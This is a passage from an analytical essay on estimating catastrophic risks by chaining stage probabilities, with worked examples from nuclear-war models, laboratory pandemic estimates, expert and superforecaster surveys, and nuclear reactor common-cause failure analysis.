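| Survey | Extinction from any engineered pandemic | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Power law, terrorism | Biological attacks | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Power law, war | Biological weapons in war | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Laboratory chain | Accidents and misuse in one kind of research | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ to 8 × 10⁻⁷ |

The highest figure is about 14,000 times the lowest. A reader who saw only the laboratory chain would think the uncertainty was a factor of 50.

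Some of this gap comes from scope. The laboratory chain, terrorism and war are largely separate routes to extinction, so their rates should add. But adding the top of the laboratory range to both power-law results gives only 2.7 × 10⁻⁶, still 80 times lower than the survey estimate. The rest of the gap comes from disagreement about whether the past is a good guide to future risk. Millett and Snyder-Beattie say their historical models leave out what they consider the main source of future risk, technology that lets many more people build advanced biological weapons, which the survey's respondents could consider.

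The ranges in the article's summary table don't show this disagreement properly. For the survey, the table gives 0.05% to 2% per century, but the 0.05% is the median answer for *natural* pandemics, so the two ends are estimates of different risks. For the power laws, it gives the war result as the low end and the terrorism result as the high end. War and terrorism are two routes to the same outcome, so the table should add the two results, for a total of about 0.019% per century.

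### Thorstad's criticism and the replies

In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, the philosopher David Thorstad writes that leading effective altruists put the chance of an existential catastrophe from biological causes by 2100 at 1.0% to 3.3%, which he thinks is too high. He objects that many of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates are orders of magnitude below that range, and that they give little credible support even for these lower figures.

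The first complaint is correct. The laboratory chain gives at most 0.008% per century, and the published power-law results add up to about 0.02%. Only the survey falls within the range that Thorstad disputes. Someone who cites the article to support a 1% to 3% risk is therefore citing an informal poll, and the other two models count against the claim unless there is good reason to set them aside.

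The second complaint is also largely right, because the last stage is arbitrary and the extrapolation is long. But Millett and Snyder-Beattie call their figures initial guesses, and their argument that reducing extinction risk is a good use of money doesn't depend on the 1% figure. Using the lowest figure from the laboratory chain, they calculate a cost of $1,600 per year of life saved, compared with at least $250,000 for reducing the risk of smaller biological disasters. If the last stage is 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the cost rises to $16,000, which is still well below $250,000.

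However, the ranking depends on counting about 10¹⁶ years of future life. When they discount future benefits at 5% a year, the laboratory chain gives a cost of $330,000 to $16 million per year of life saved, and they accept that ordinary healthcare would then be better value. The lack of a range for the extinction stage matters much more to a reader who discounts the future.

One of their replies is that uncertainty "is not cause for reassurance". When an estimate is very low, being unsure about it usually raises the expected risk, because the true value can be far higher but can't fall below zero. If the probability for the extinction stage is exactly 1 in 10,000, that is also its mean. If it could be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, evenly on a logarithmic scale, the mean is about 1 in 4,600. If the range is 1 in a million to 1 in 100, the mean is about 1 in 920, eleven times the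 original figure. The mean rises this way only if 1 in 10,000 is the median. If an analyst meant it as the mean, it already accounts for the high values, and widening the range around it doesn't change the expected risk.

The same reasoning applies to the choice of model. Lipsitch and Inglesby had argued that a small chance of an error in Fouchier's calculation would outweigh his result. Here, someone who thinks the survey has only a 1% chance of being right should still add 1% of its 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, or 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ a year, to their estimate. That is more than the two published power-law results combined, so a sceptic can't show that the risk is negligible by pointing out that the models are poor. But reaching a 1% risk by 2100 would take a weight of about one half on the survey, because the other models contribute so little. Thorstad and the people he criticizes disagree mainly about that weight,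 and none of the three models helps to settle it.

Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017) argue in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* that even a highly uncertain explicit estimate is better than an implicit one, because people can see what they disagree about and are less prone to the usual biases about small probabilities. That is a good reason to publish the 1 in 10,000 figure, and an equally good reason to publish a range with it. They propose that funders add the expected cost of a pandemic to the price of each risky grant. With Gryphon's figures as Millett and Snyder-Beattie report them, the charge would be 50 times higher at the top of the range than at the bottom, even without including uncertainty about the number of deaths.

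## Taking stage probabilities from experts and forecasters

Millett and Snyder-Beattie themselves chose the 1 in 10,000 probability for their last stage. When no counts exist, an analyst can instead ask a panel and pool the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has run the largest surveys of this kind on nuclear war and on epidemics that people cause, by accident or on purpose. It asks both subject experts and superforecasters, people who outperformed others in earlier forecasting tournaments.

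### Wording the question

A usable question names a date and an outcome that someone can check later. In FRI's nuclear survey, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked for the probability that, by 2045, nuclear weapons will kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. They call this a nuclear catastrophe.

A chain also needs conditional probabilities. The participants considered a list of events that might happen before 2030. For each one, they gave the probability of the event, the probability of a catastrophe if it happens, and the probability of a catastrophe if it doesn't. These numbers have to fit together:

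P(catastrophe) = P(event) × P(catastrophe given event) + P(no event) × P(catastrophe given no event).

Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 5%, the chance that China invades Taiwan at 25%, and the risk of catastrophe given an invasion at 11.5%. The risk without an invasion has to be about 2.8%. The overall forecast must lie between the two conditional forecasts. A third of the participants (50 of 151) broke this rule or contradicted their own written reasons at least once. The researchers dropped those answers, which made up fewer than 5% of the forecasts.

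A forecast "given an event" can reflect what the event reveals as well as what it causes. An arms control agreement, for example, might lower someone's forecast because it shows that relations have improved, or because it limits the number of weapons. In the survey of events, participants could count both reasons. In a second survey, about policies, Williams and colleagues told participants to count only what the policy itself would cause. A chained estimate needs forecasts that count both, but someone choosing between actions needs forecasts of what each action would cause, as Kennedy's advisers did in 1962. According to a history of the crisis cited by the Carnegie Endowment, the hawks favoured whatever was most likely to get the missiles out of Cuba, and the doves favoured whatever was least likely to end in nuclear war.

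Nobody can score a forecast about 2045 yet, so Williams and colleagues added some questions that resolve in 2026 and asked each participant to predict what the median expert would say. They cite evidence that the second method can elicit forecasts as accurate as those scored against real outcomes, but this evidence can only come from questions that have already resolved.

### Nuclear catastrophe by 2045

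The experts had at least five years of relevant experience, or two years and a relevant graduate degree. They and the superforecasters answered the first survey between March and May 2024.

| Group | People | Median | Middle half of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 110 | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| US public | 401 | 10% | 1% to 35% |

The last column shows how much the participants disagreed. Each gave a single probability, so the range doesn't show how sure any of them was. Half of the experts' answers fell outside the range, a quarter above 18.5% and a quarter below 1%.

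Converted to constant annual rates, the two panels' medians are about 0.25% and 0.05%. Both fall within Hellman's range of 0.02% to 0.5%, but Hellman counted only wars that start over Cuba, while the panels considered every cause.

The next table gives the median answers for some of the events. "Detonation" excludes tests, and "conflict" means one that causes more than 500 deaths in a year.

| Event before 2030 | Experts: probability | Experts: risk of catastrophe multiplied by | Superforecasters: probability | Superforecasters: risk of catastrophe multiplied by |
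|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate detonation | 1% | 4 | 0.5% | 6.7 |
| Inadvertent detonation | 1.3% | 3 | 0.1% | 3 |
| Accidental detonation | 1% | 1 | 0.05% | 1 |
| Russia–US conflict | 5% | 3.1 | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| Chinese invasion of Taiwan | 25% | 2.3 | 19% | 1.9 |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | 1.5 | 30% | 1.2 |

The median participant thought an accidental detonation would leave the risk unchanged, and roughly 15% thought it would lower the risk because it would frighten governments into taking precautions.

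Williams and colleagues used Barrett and colleagues' definition of an inadvertent detonation, so the estimates can be compared. The experts' 1.3% covers less than six years, or about 0.23% a year. That is about a quarter of Barrett's median of 0.9%, although the survey question covered every nuclear-armed country and Barrett's model covered only two. The superforecasters' figure is about a fiftieth of Barrett's. Both panels evidently thought a launch after a false alarm was much less likely than the uniform prior implies, but they had no more data on such decisions than Barrett did.

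The first row of the table gives imperfect estimates for Hellman's last stage, escalation from first use to full-scale war. Multiplying the experts' median risk of 5% by 4 gives 20%, which is inside Hellman's range of 10% to 50%. The superforecasters' figures give 6.7%, which is below it. Both estimates include catastrophes unconnected with the detonation, and each multiplies two medians that may come from different people.

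### Multiplying medians

Suppose that three experts estimate two stages.

| | First stage | Second stage, given the first | Own product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Expert B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Expert C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.09 |

The product of the stage medians is 0.25, but the median of the experts' own products is 0.09. Experts A and B agree on the overall probability and disagree only about which stage is less likely. Taking the median of each stage separately discards that agreement.

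Multiplying the stage medians can also give a result below the median of the experts' own products. If the experts answer (0.9, 0.3), (0.3, 0.9) and (0.3, 0.3), the stage medians multiply to 0.09, but the median product is 0.27. The two methods agree when the experts rank in the same order on both stages, because the same expert then gives the median at each stage.

In the nuclear survey, the experts can't rank in the same order by starting probability and by multiplier. An expert who starts at 18.5% can multiply the risk by at most 5.4 before it reaches 100%. For a deliberate detonation, a quarter of the experts gave a multiplier of about 31 or more, which is possible only with a starting probability of about 3% or lower.

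The policy survey shows how large the problem is, because Williams and colleagues published both the median relative reduction in risk and the median of the individual experts' percentage-point reductions.

| Policy | Median risk (5%) × median relative reduction | Median of the experts' own reductions |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network | 1.25 points | 0.85 points |
| All nuclear-armed states ratify the test-ban treaty | 0.5 points | 0.05 points |
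| Treaty to stop producing material for weapons | 0.45 points | 0.01 points |
| All six general policies together | 2.5 points | 2 points |

For the treaty on weapons material, multiplying the median starting risk by the median policy effect overstates the typical expert's answer by a factor of 45. An expert's estimated reduction in percentage points is tiny if either the starting risk or the policy's effect is tiny, so more experts estimate a tiny reduction than estimate a tiny value for either factor alone. Also, 42% of the experts thought this treaty would have no effect, which puts the median reduction just above zero.

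The remedy is to multiply each person's own stage probabilities and then pool the products. This requires the same people to answer every stage, so an analyst who takes stages from different surveys can't do it. If both stage medians are 0.5, for example, that analyst can conclude only that the median product is between 0 and 0.5.

Ordinary means suit routes, whose probabilities add, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. Williams and colleagues used them to estimate each conflict's share of the blame for a catastrophe, so that the shares would total 100%. Geometric means suit stages, whose probabilities multiply, because the geometric mean of a product is the product of the geometric means. For experts A, B and C, geometric means give 0.127 whether we average each stage and then multiply, or multiply each expert's stages and then average. Ordinary means give 0.25 the first way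 and 0.14 the second. But a single zero makes a geometric mean zero, and two of the nuclear experts put the risk of catastrophe at exactly zero.

Dividing medians carries the same danger, because the ratio need not match what the typical participant believed. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports forecasts for engineered pathogens from a tournament that FRI held in 2022. The superforecasters' medians were 0.8% for a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and 0.01% for extinction. The biosecurity experts' medians were 3% and 1%. Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median suggests that such a catastrophe would end in extinction with a probability of 1 in 80 for the superforecasters and 1 in 3 for the experts. Both are far above Millett and Snyder-Beattie's 1 in 10,000, partly because Millett and Snyder-Beattie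 start from a much smaller pandemic.

In a 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute calculated the share of global catastrophe risk this century that each respondent attributed to AI, then took the median. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median of 67% among experts, assuming that AI progresses rapidly by 2030. Dividing the group medians, 10% for AI-caused catastrophe by 15% for catastrophe from any cause, gives the same result in this case.

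### Pooling published estimates

Luisa Rodriguez, who wrote the 2019 Rethink Priorities review, pooled whole estimates instead of individual answers. Three of them gave a yearly probability of nuclear war between the United States and Russia:

- 0.9%, the median from Barrett's simulation, which covers only inadvertent war;
- 0.24%, from a 2015 survey of 50 national security experts;
- 0.01%, from forecasts that superforecasters made in 2018 for the company Good Judgment Inc.

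Their simple average is 0.38%. Rodriguez used it for lack of time and warned that it was "deceptively precise".

The last estimate multiplies two probabilities from superforecasters. They gave a 1% chance that a state would kill someone in a nuclear attack before 2021, and a 3% chance, given such an attack, that one would kill someone in Russia. The product is 0.03%, or about 0.01% a year. Rodriguez had first used 2% for the first stage, and correcting it to 1% lowered the average only from 0.39% to 0.38%. Barrett's figure makes up 78% of the total, so halving the lowest estimate barely changes the average.

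A reader suggested a geometric mean, which gives 0.13%, a third of the published figure. That method suits rough measurements of the same quantity, each as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, but these three sources measure different quantities because they cover different causes and periods. The simple average makes sense for someone who thinks one of the three sources is right but can't tell which.

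Rodriguez gave no range for the 0.38% estimate. The inputs run from 0.01% to 0.9%, which reflects disagreement between methods. Barrett's 90% interval, which reaches 7%, reflects one team's uncertainty, but it did not affect the pooled estimate because Rodriguez averaged the medians. Using Barrett's mean of 2% instead of the median would have raised the pooled estimate from 0.38% to 0.75%.

### Epidemics with and without help from AI

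The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Participants forecast how large language models (LLMs), the systems behind AI chatbots, would affect the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people.

| Condition | Median expert's probability for 2028 |
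|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with protections against misuse of AI models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA | 0.4% |

The bars on FRI's charts are 95% confidence intervals for the median. They show how much the median might move if FRI surveyed another group of similar experts. With 46 answers sorted from lowest to highest, such an interval runs roughly from the 17th to the 30th, so most of the answers can fall outside it. The interval would narrow if FRI surveyed more experts, even if they disagreed just as much. An analyst who used it as the range for a stage's probability would greatly understate the uncertainty.

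Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, which met the condition for the 1.5% forecast. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a later survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, which FRI planned after August 2025. The median forecast for 2028 was only 0.3%, even though the outcome now also included outbreaks that cost at least $1 trillion. The panels were different, and the second may have doubted that a test score means much in a laboratory. People may also overestimate how far a hypothetical result would change their minds. An analyst therefore shouldn't assume that a panel's conditional forecast will become its forecast once the condition is met.

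The middle half of the later panel's estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. This range again reflects disagreement between people, and it is proportionally much wider than the nuclear experts' range.

Parry and colleagues could also check the panel's estimate of one possible stage against a randomized trial run by the nonprofit Active Site, in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Half had only the internet, and half also had LLMs from mid-2025.

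| Share of novices who completed all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Whole panel's median forecast | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The two results differ by about one person. The panel's forecast for novices with LLMs was five times too high, and the virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off. The earlier panel had instead underestimated how quickly AI would improve on the written test. In both cases, knowing the subject didn't ensure an accurate stage probability.

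FRI then surveyed 65 of the 77 participants again. After learning the results, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If the risk were proportional to novices' success, correcting a stage value that was five times too high would lower the forecast by more than this. The smaller cut could be reasonable, because the trial tested models from 2025, the forecast was for 2028, and novices are only one route to an outbreak. When the participants imagined a repeat trial in which 25% of novices with LLMs and 5% of the others succeeded, their median forecast rose to 0.7%. It was 1.3% when they imagined 50% of novices with LLMs succeeding.

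The answers were also closer together in the second survey. By then the participants had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial results, so some of them may simply have moved towards the group. The narrower range is not evidence that the median became more accurate.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models attacks by lone individuals using expert judgment and past cases. If AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and helped with attack plans, the yearly probability of an epidemic from such attacks might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. This increase is nearly sevenfold, compared with four- to fivefold in FRI's first epidemic study. Because both studies rely on expert judgment, their similar results only modestly support each other.

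### Whether splitting a question helps

The usual argument for splitting an estimate into stages is that people judge small, concrete questions better than large, vague ones. *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (Gomez, Rios and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of judgment in 96 people, whose pay depended partly on accuracy. In April 2019, they forecast whether Theresa May would call an election within 30 days, whether Coca-Cola's chief executive would announce a marijuana-based drink, and whether Rafael Nadal would enter a hard-court competition.

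For each question, participants first gave a direct probability that the person would act. They then estimated the lowest chance of success at which the person would act, and the actual chance of success. Someone who thinks the actual chance exceeds the minimum should give a direct probability above 50%. About 30% of the 288 sets of answers failed this test, and 64% of participants failed it at least once. When participants could revise their direct forecasts, they made only 12.8% of the inconsistent answers consistent, and 3.5% of the consistent ones inconsistent.

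So estimates built from parts often disagree with direct estimates of the whole, and working through the parts doesn't by itself reconcile them. The consistency test doesn't show which is closer to the truth. It also concerns a model of one person's decision, not a sequence of events that must all happen, so it can't show whether multiplying stage probabilities gives totals that are too low.

Known biases suggest that the effect of splitting an estimate depends on the stages. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* summarizes research in which people overestimated rare events, underestimated very likely ones and avoided probabilities near 0 or 1. If a chain has ten stages with a true probability of 99% each, and a cautious expert says 95% for each, the expert's product is 60% when the true one is 90%. If there are two stages with a true probability of 1% each, and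 the expert says 3% for each, the expert's product is nine times the true one. Splitting therefore tends to lower the total when it adds nearly certain stages and to raise it when the stages are unlikely. Merging nearly certain stages reduces the underestimate.

Researchers now run similar experiments on AI forecasters, which can answer many more questions than a human panel. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) tested adding research on subquestions to the research on the main question. The AI did the extra research two days later, so it had more information and more recent news. A fair test of splitting a question into subquestions would use the same research for the forecasts with and without the split.

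*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) describes a different way for AI to split a forecast. The AI starts from a base probability, converts it to odds, and multiplies the odds by a factor for each piece of evidence. For example, a base probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Two pieces of evidence that each triple the odds bring them to 9 to 9, or 50%. Unlike adding a stage, adding a factor can raise the probability as well as lower it. Multiplying assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, given the outcome. If both pieces in the example come from the same news report, the odds should triple only once, and the probability is 25%.

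## Testing whether the stages depend on one another

Two clues from the same news report should move a forecast only once, and analysts can make a similar mistake with the stages of a chain. If one cause drives two stages, or one doubtful judgement supplies both of their values, multiplying them as if they were separate gives a wrong total, a wrong range or both. Four checks catch most of these errors:

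1. For each stage, ask which cases its value describes. They should be only the cases in which all the earlier stages have happened.
2. Look for a condition that would make several stages likelier at once. Either add it to the chain or estimate the later stages with it in mind.
3. Find out where each value came from. If two values come from the same data or the same person's judgement, they are probably wrong in the same direction.
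4. Recompute the range under different links. Draw the uncertain values independently, then in step (both high or both low together), and in opposition if there is a reason to expect that.

The first two checks test for event dependence and the last two for shared uncertainty, and a chain can pass one pair while failing the other.

### Which cases a value describes

As written, Hellman's chain passes the first check, because the people whose odds he used were judging a crisis that had already begun, and he defined escalation as following a first nuclear use. It is harder to tell whether someone estimating a conditional probability has the right cases in mind.

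Suppose that nine Cuban-type crises in ten are mild and one is severe. In a mild crisis there is a 5% chance of nuclear use, and a 5% chance that such use leads to full-scale war. In a severe crisis both chances are 50%. Then, per crisis,

P(nuclear use) = 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% = 9.5%

P(full-scale war) = 0.9 × 5% × 5% + 0.1 × 50% × 50% = 2.7%.

The conditional probability of escalation is 2.7/9.5, or about 29%. An analyst who assumes an average crisis would instead weight the 5% and the 50% by how common the two kinds of crisis are, which gives 9.5% for escalation too. That would put the chance of full-scale war at 0.9%, a third of the correct 2.7%. The estimate is too low because severe crises make up only 10% of all crises but 53% of those that go nuclear.

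Even within the Cuban route, the risk of escalation depends on how nuclear weapons are first used. In his Stanford University handout, Hellman quotes the historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who thought that Kennedy would have faced enormous pressure at least to destroy Cuba if Soviet troops had used battlefield nuclear weapons. A nuclear torpedo fired at a destroyer might have left him more options, but Hellman used the same probability range for both cases.

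### Causes that act on several stages

On Saturday 27 October 1962, a Soviet missile brought down an American spy plane over Cuba. The same day, another American spy plane got lost on a flight from Alaska and entered Soviet airspace, and Soviet fighters took off to shoot it down. American destroyers also forced a Soviet submarine carrying a nuclear torpedo to surface that day. The day before, a Soviet convoy had set out to move a nuclear cruise missile within range of the American base at Guantánamo Bay. One of its vehicles fell into a ravine in the dark, and some of the soldiers thought at first that they were under attack.

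An analyst who multiplied the everyday frequencies of these incidents would conclude that all four were very unlikely to happen within two days. They happened together because the crisis had led both countries to put their forces on alert and close to each other.

Barrett and colleagues dealt with this cause through their separate crisis branch, but their model still treats the timing of terrorist nuclear attacks as independent of crises. They acknowledge that real terrorists might time an attack to coincide with one. When launches are possible only in a crisis, the median rate of leader-level alarms from terrorism is 0.00008% a year, because an attack has to fall by chance within the 0.16% of the time that crises take up. If every attack came during a crisis, perhaps because it started one, the rate would be about 600 times higher, or 0.05% a year. Ordinary false alarms already contribute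 0.3% a year, so even if the independence assumption makes the terrorism rate hundreds of times too low, correcting it would raise the total alarm rate by only about a sixth.

In the laboratory chains, the cause to look for is an infection that nobody notices, which is likelier to spread and also likely to be missing from the accident record. Lipsitch and Inglesby applied one range for spread to every infection. Suppose that recorded infections occur at their rate of 0.2% a year and spread 5% of the time, and that there is one unnoticed infection for every two recorded ones, which spreads 60% of the time. The yearly probability of a pandemic is then

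0.2% × 5% + 0.1% × 60% = 0.07%,

seven times the figure for recorded infections alone. The analyst can add a separate route for unnoticed infections, or use a spread value that averages over both kinds, which in this example is 23%.

### What the published estimates assumed

The table applies the first three checks to the main nuclear and pandemic chains.

| Estimate | Conditioned on | Assumed independent | Not discussed |
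|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman | Each stage on the ones before it | Timing of crises, through a constant rate | Whether both 10–50% ranges could be wrong in the same direction |
| Barrett and colleagues | Promotion and launch on calm or crisis; promotion also on the number of past alarms | Nearly all the uncertain inputs; timing of alarms, attacks and crises | Whether one error could affect the launch probabilities for both calm and crisis |
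| Lipsitch and Inglesby | Spread on an infection | Spread and the way the infection happened | Whether infections missing from the record spread more easily |
| Fouchier | Spread on an infection in a vaccinated, treated and quarantined worker | Containment, drugs, reduced shedding and quarantine | How much protection remains when nobody notices the exposure |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie | Extinction on a pandemic | Extinction and the pandemic's origin; accident rates and country | Whether the multipliers could be wrong in the same direction |

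Both laboratory chains have the same gap, the unnoticed infection, which concerns event dependence. The gaps in the other three rows concern shared uncertainty, and its effect depends on how the analyst combines the values. The false-alarm model adds the calm and crisis branches, so an error shared by the two launch probabilities widens the range of the total but leaves the mean the same. When uncertain values are multiplied, a shared error widens the range and also raises the mean. When one value is divided by another, as in Gryphon's comparisons of laboratories, a shared error largely cancels and the range narrows.

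### Hellman's chain with its last two values linked

Hellman's ranges for nuclear use and escalation, both 10% to 50%, reflect his view of how leaders behave under extreme pressure. If he was too pessimistic about use, he was probably too pessimistic about escalation as well.

The two stages could also be linked in the opposite direction. If Kennedy's odds referred to full-scale war, they fix the product of the two stages' probabilities, so a higher chance of nuclear use would imply a lower chance that it escalates.

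In the table, the crisis rate is fixed at 2% a year, and the other two values come from distributions that are uniform on a logarithmic scale.

| Method | Range per year | Top divided by bottom | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint multiplication | 0.02% to 0.5% | 25 | – |
| 90% interval, independent draws | 0.033% to 0.30% | 9 | 0.12% |
| 90% interval, draws in step | 0.023% to 0.43% | 18 | 0.15% |
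| Draws in exact opposition | 0.1% | 1 | 0.1% |

The median is 0.1% however the draws are linked. The mean is about a fifth higher when the values move in step than when they are independent. In that case the same value X enters twice, and

mean of X² = (mean of X)² + variance of X.

X has a mean of 24.9%, whose square is 6.2%. Adding the variance of 1.3 percentage points gives 7.5%. Multiplying that by the crisis rate gives 0.15%. The increase is modest because Hellman's ranges are fairly narrow. If two stages each ranged from 0.1% to 10%, linking them would multiply the mean of their product by about 2.3.

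### Whether multiplying ranges overstates the uncertainty

Beard and colleagues are right that multiplying ranges overstates the uncertainty in Hellman's chain if the stages are drawn independently. The 90% interval then spans a factor of 9, whereas multiplying the ranges gives a factor of 25.

Part of that difference comes from comparing a full range with a 90% interval. A fairer test multiplies the 90% intervals for each stage, which run from 10.8% to 46.1%. With the 2% crisis rate, this gives 0.023% to 0.43%, the same interval as for draws in step. The two match because, when positive values move perfectly in step, the 95th percentile of their product is the product of their 95th percentiles. Multiplying these intervals is correct in that case, and it overstates the uncertainty only to the extent that the stages' errors are independent.

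If the two values are drawn independently, Hellman's total has a 0.5% chance of exceeding the product of their 95th percentiles. If both are always drawn at the same percentile, the chance is 5%. No dependence between them can raise it above 10%, because at least one value would have to exceed its own 95th percentile, and each has a 5% chance of doing so.

Dependence between stages matters far more in longer chains. If six stages each range from 10% to 50%, the product of the high ends is 15,625 times the product of the low ends. The 90% interval spans a factor of about 43 if the draws are independent and about 5,900 if they are perfectly correlated. Someone who objects to the 15,625 figure for the reasons Beard and colleagues give still has to decide which of the other two figures is closer to the truth.

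Two errors in how a range is made can also offset each other. Hellman entered the crisis rate as a single number but thought that 1% or 4% was arguable. That rate comes from a count of crises, so there is little reason to expect its error to match the errors in his judgements about leaders. If the crisis rate is drawn independently from 1% to 4%, and the other two values are drawn so that they rise and fall together, the 90% interval is 0.02% to 0.51% a year. This is almost exactly the range that Hellman published. Multiplying the endpoints overstated the uncertainty in two stages, and leaving out the uncertainty in the crisis rate offset this.

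The direction of a link between stages can matter as much as its strength. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate of expected deaths multiplies ranges for the chance of spread, the share of people infected and the share of those who die. Without rounding, the result runs from about 1,700 to 1.9 million deaths per laboratory-year, a factor of 1,140. A virus that spreads easily is more likely to start a pandemic and infects more people if it does, so the first two values should rise and fall together. If deadliness is independent of both, the 90% interval is about 5,000 to 640,000, a factor of 127. If the deadliest viruses are always the worst at spreading, the whole range shrinks to between 32,000 and 101,000. Such a trade-off is common in nature, but nobody knows whether it would hold for an engineered virus.

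### When only unconditional probabilities are known

Sometimes an analyst has a probability for each stage but not for one stage given another, perhaps because the values come from separate studies. With unconditional probabilities a and b, the Fréchet bounds are

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(a, b).

The upper limit holds because two events can't both happen more often than the rarer one does. The lower limit holds because two events whose probabilities add up to more than 100% must overlap.

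| Probability of each of two stages | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 81% | 90% |
| 50% | 0 | 25% | 50% |
| 10% | 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 0 | 0.000001% | 0.01% |

The limits are of little use unless both stages are likely. Suppose Hellman's two 50% figures were unconditional, each giving the share of all Cuban crises in which that kind of event occurs. The risk of full-scale war could then be anything from zero to 1% a year, twice his highest estimate. Catastrophe chains usually contain unlikely stages, so the lower limit is usually zero and the upper limit is just the probability of the least likely stage.

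Knowing the direction of the dependence can narrow the range. If A makes B more likely, or at least no less likely, the lower limit rises from zero to the ordinary product, ab, and the upper limit doesn't change.

Knowing the strength of the dependence settles the matter, but it has to be known very precisely when the events are rare. If r is the correlation between the two events, then

P(A and B) = ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)).

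If two events each have a probability of 1 in 10,000 and their correlation is zero, the probability that both happen is 1 in 100 million. With a correlation of 0.01, which most people would call negligible, it rises to about 1 in a million. An expert who says that two rare failures are "practically unrelated" could therefore mean either of two probabilities that differ by a factor of a hundred.

### How reactor safety analysts met the problem

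Engineers ran into this difficulty when they first estimated the probability of a serious accident at an American nuclear power plant, in the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). A reactor has backup systems so that one failure doesn't cause an accident. If the backups fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is tiny, but a single fault in design, maintenance or power supply can disable several at once. The NRC published a separate appendix on these common-cause failures, which it called common mode failures, and on ways to bound them.

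One calculation estimated the probability that three particular neighbouring control rods, which stop the chain reaction, would all fail. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 times. For the low estimate, the analysts assumed that the rods fail independently, which gives 10⁻¹². For the high estimate, they assumed that in 1% of the cases where one rod fails, all three do, which gives 10⁻⁶. They reported the geometric mean of the two, 10⁻⁹.

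In 1977 the NRC set up a seven-person review group under H. W. Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) wrote in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". They thought the low model was absurd and saw no reason why the truth should lie midway between the two models on a logarithmic scale. The ordinary average of the same two numbers is 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 500 times higher than the logarithmic midpoint. The high model isn't a true upper limit either, because the probability is 10⁻⁴ if the rods always fail together. The possible values above the low model therefore span eight orders of magnitude.

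The reviewers preferred an analysis that counted failures of the whole shutdown system. A test had found the system inoperable at one American-designed reactor in Germany, and NRC staff divided this one failure by 659 reactor-years of experience to get a rate of 0.15% a year. If tests are monthly, a fault goes undetected for about two weeks on average, so the chance that the system is out of order when needed is about 6 in 100,000, four to five times the study's estimate. A count of whole-system failures includes every form of dependence, so analysts don't have to model it. One failure is little evidence, but analysts have even less for the later stages of a nuclear war.

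For cases without enough data, Lewis and colleagues recommended giving bounds instead of a single number, varying the method of calculation to see how far the bounds move, and carrying the uncertainty through every later step. They added that the bounds must be narrow enough to be useful, which rules out the low model for the rods and often the limits in the table above.

The review group couldn't say whether the study's overall probability of a core melt was too high or too low. The study had ignored some common causes of failure, which lowered the estimate, and operators' ability to improvise during an accident, which raised it. But the group was certain that the error bands were too narrow. It rejected the study's uncertainty factor of five, partly because common-cause failures couldn't be quantified. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* defended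 the study against the charge of optimism and judged that its mean was most likely 12 times too high, but it also found the error bars too small by a factor of 13.

Besides having common causes, stages can be linked because their estimated values come from the same data. Apostolakis, the risk analyst whom Hellman cites, and Kaplan described this link, the state-of-knowledge correlation, in 1981. It also raises the mean in Hellman's chain. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues show in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2017) that ignoring the correlation makes both the mean and the spread too small. The error is largest when more than two of the multiplied values share a source, or when the shared value is very uncertain. It shrinks as analysts collect separate data for each component.

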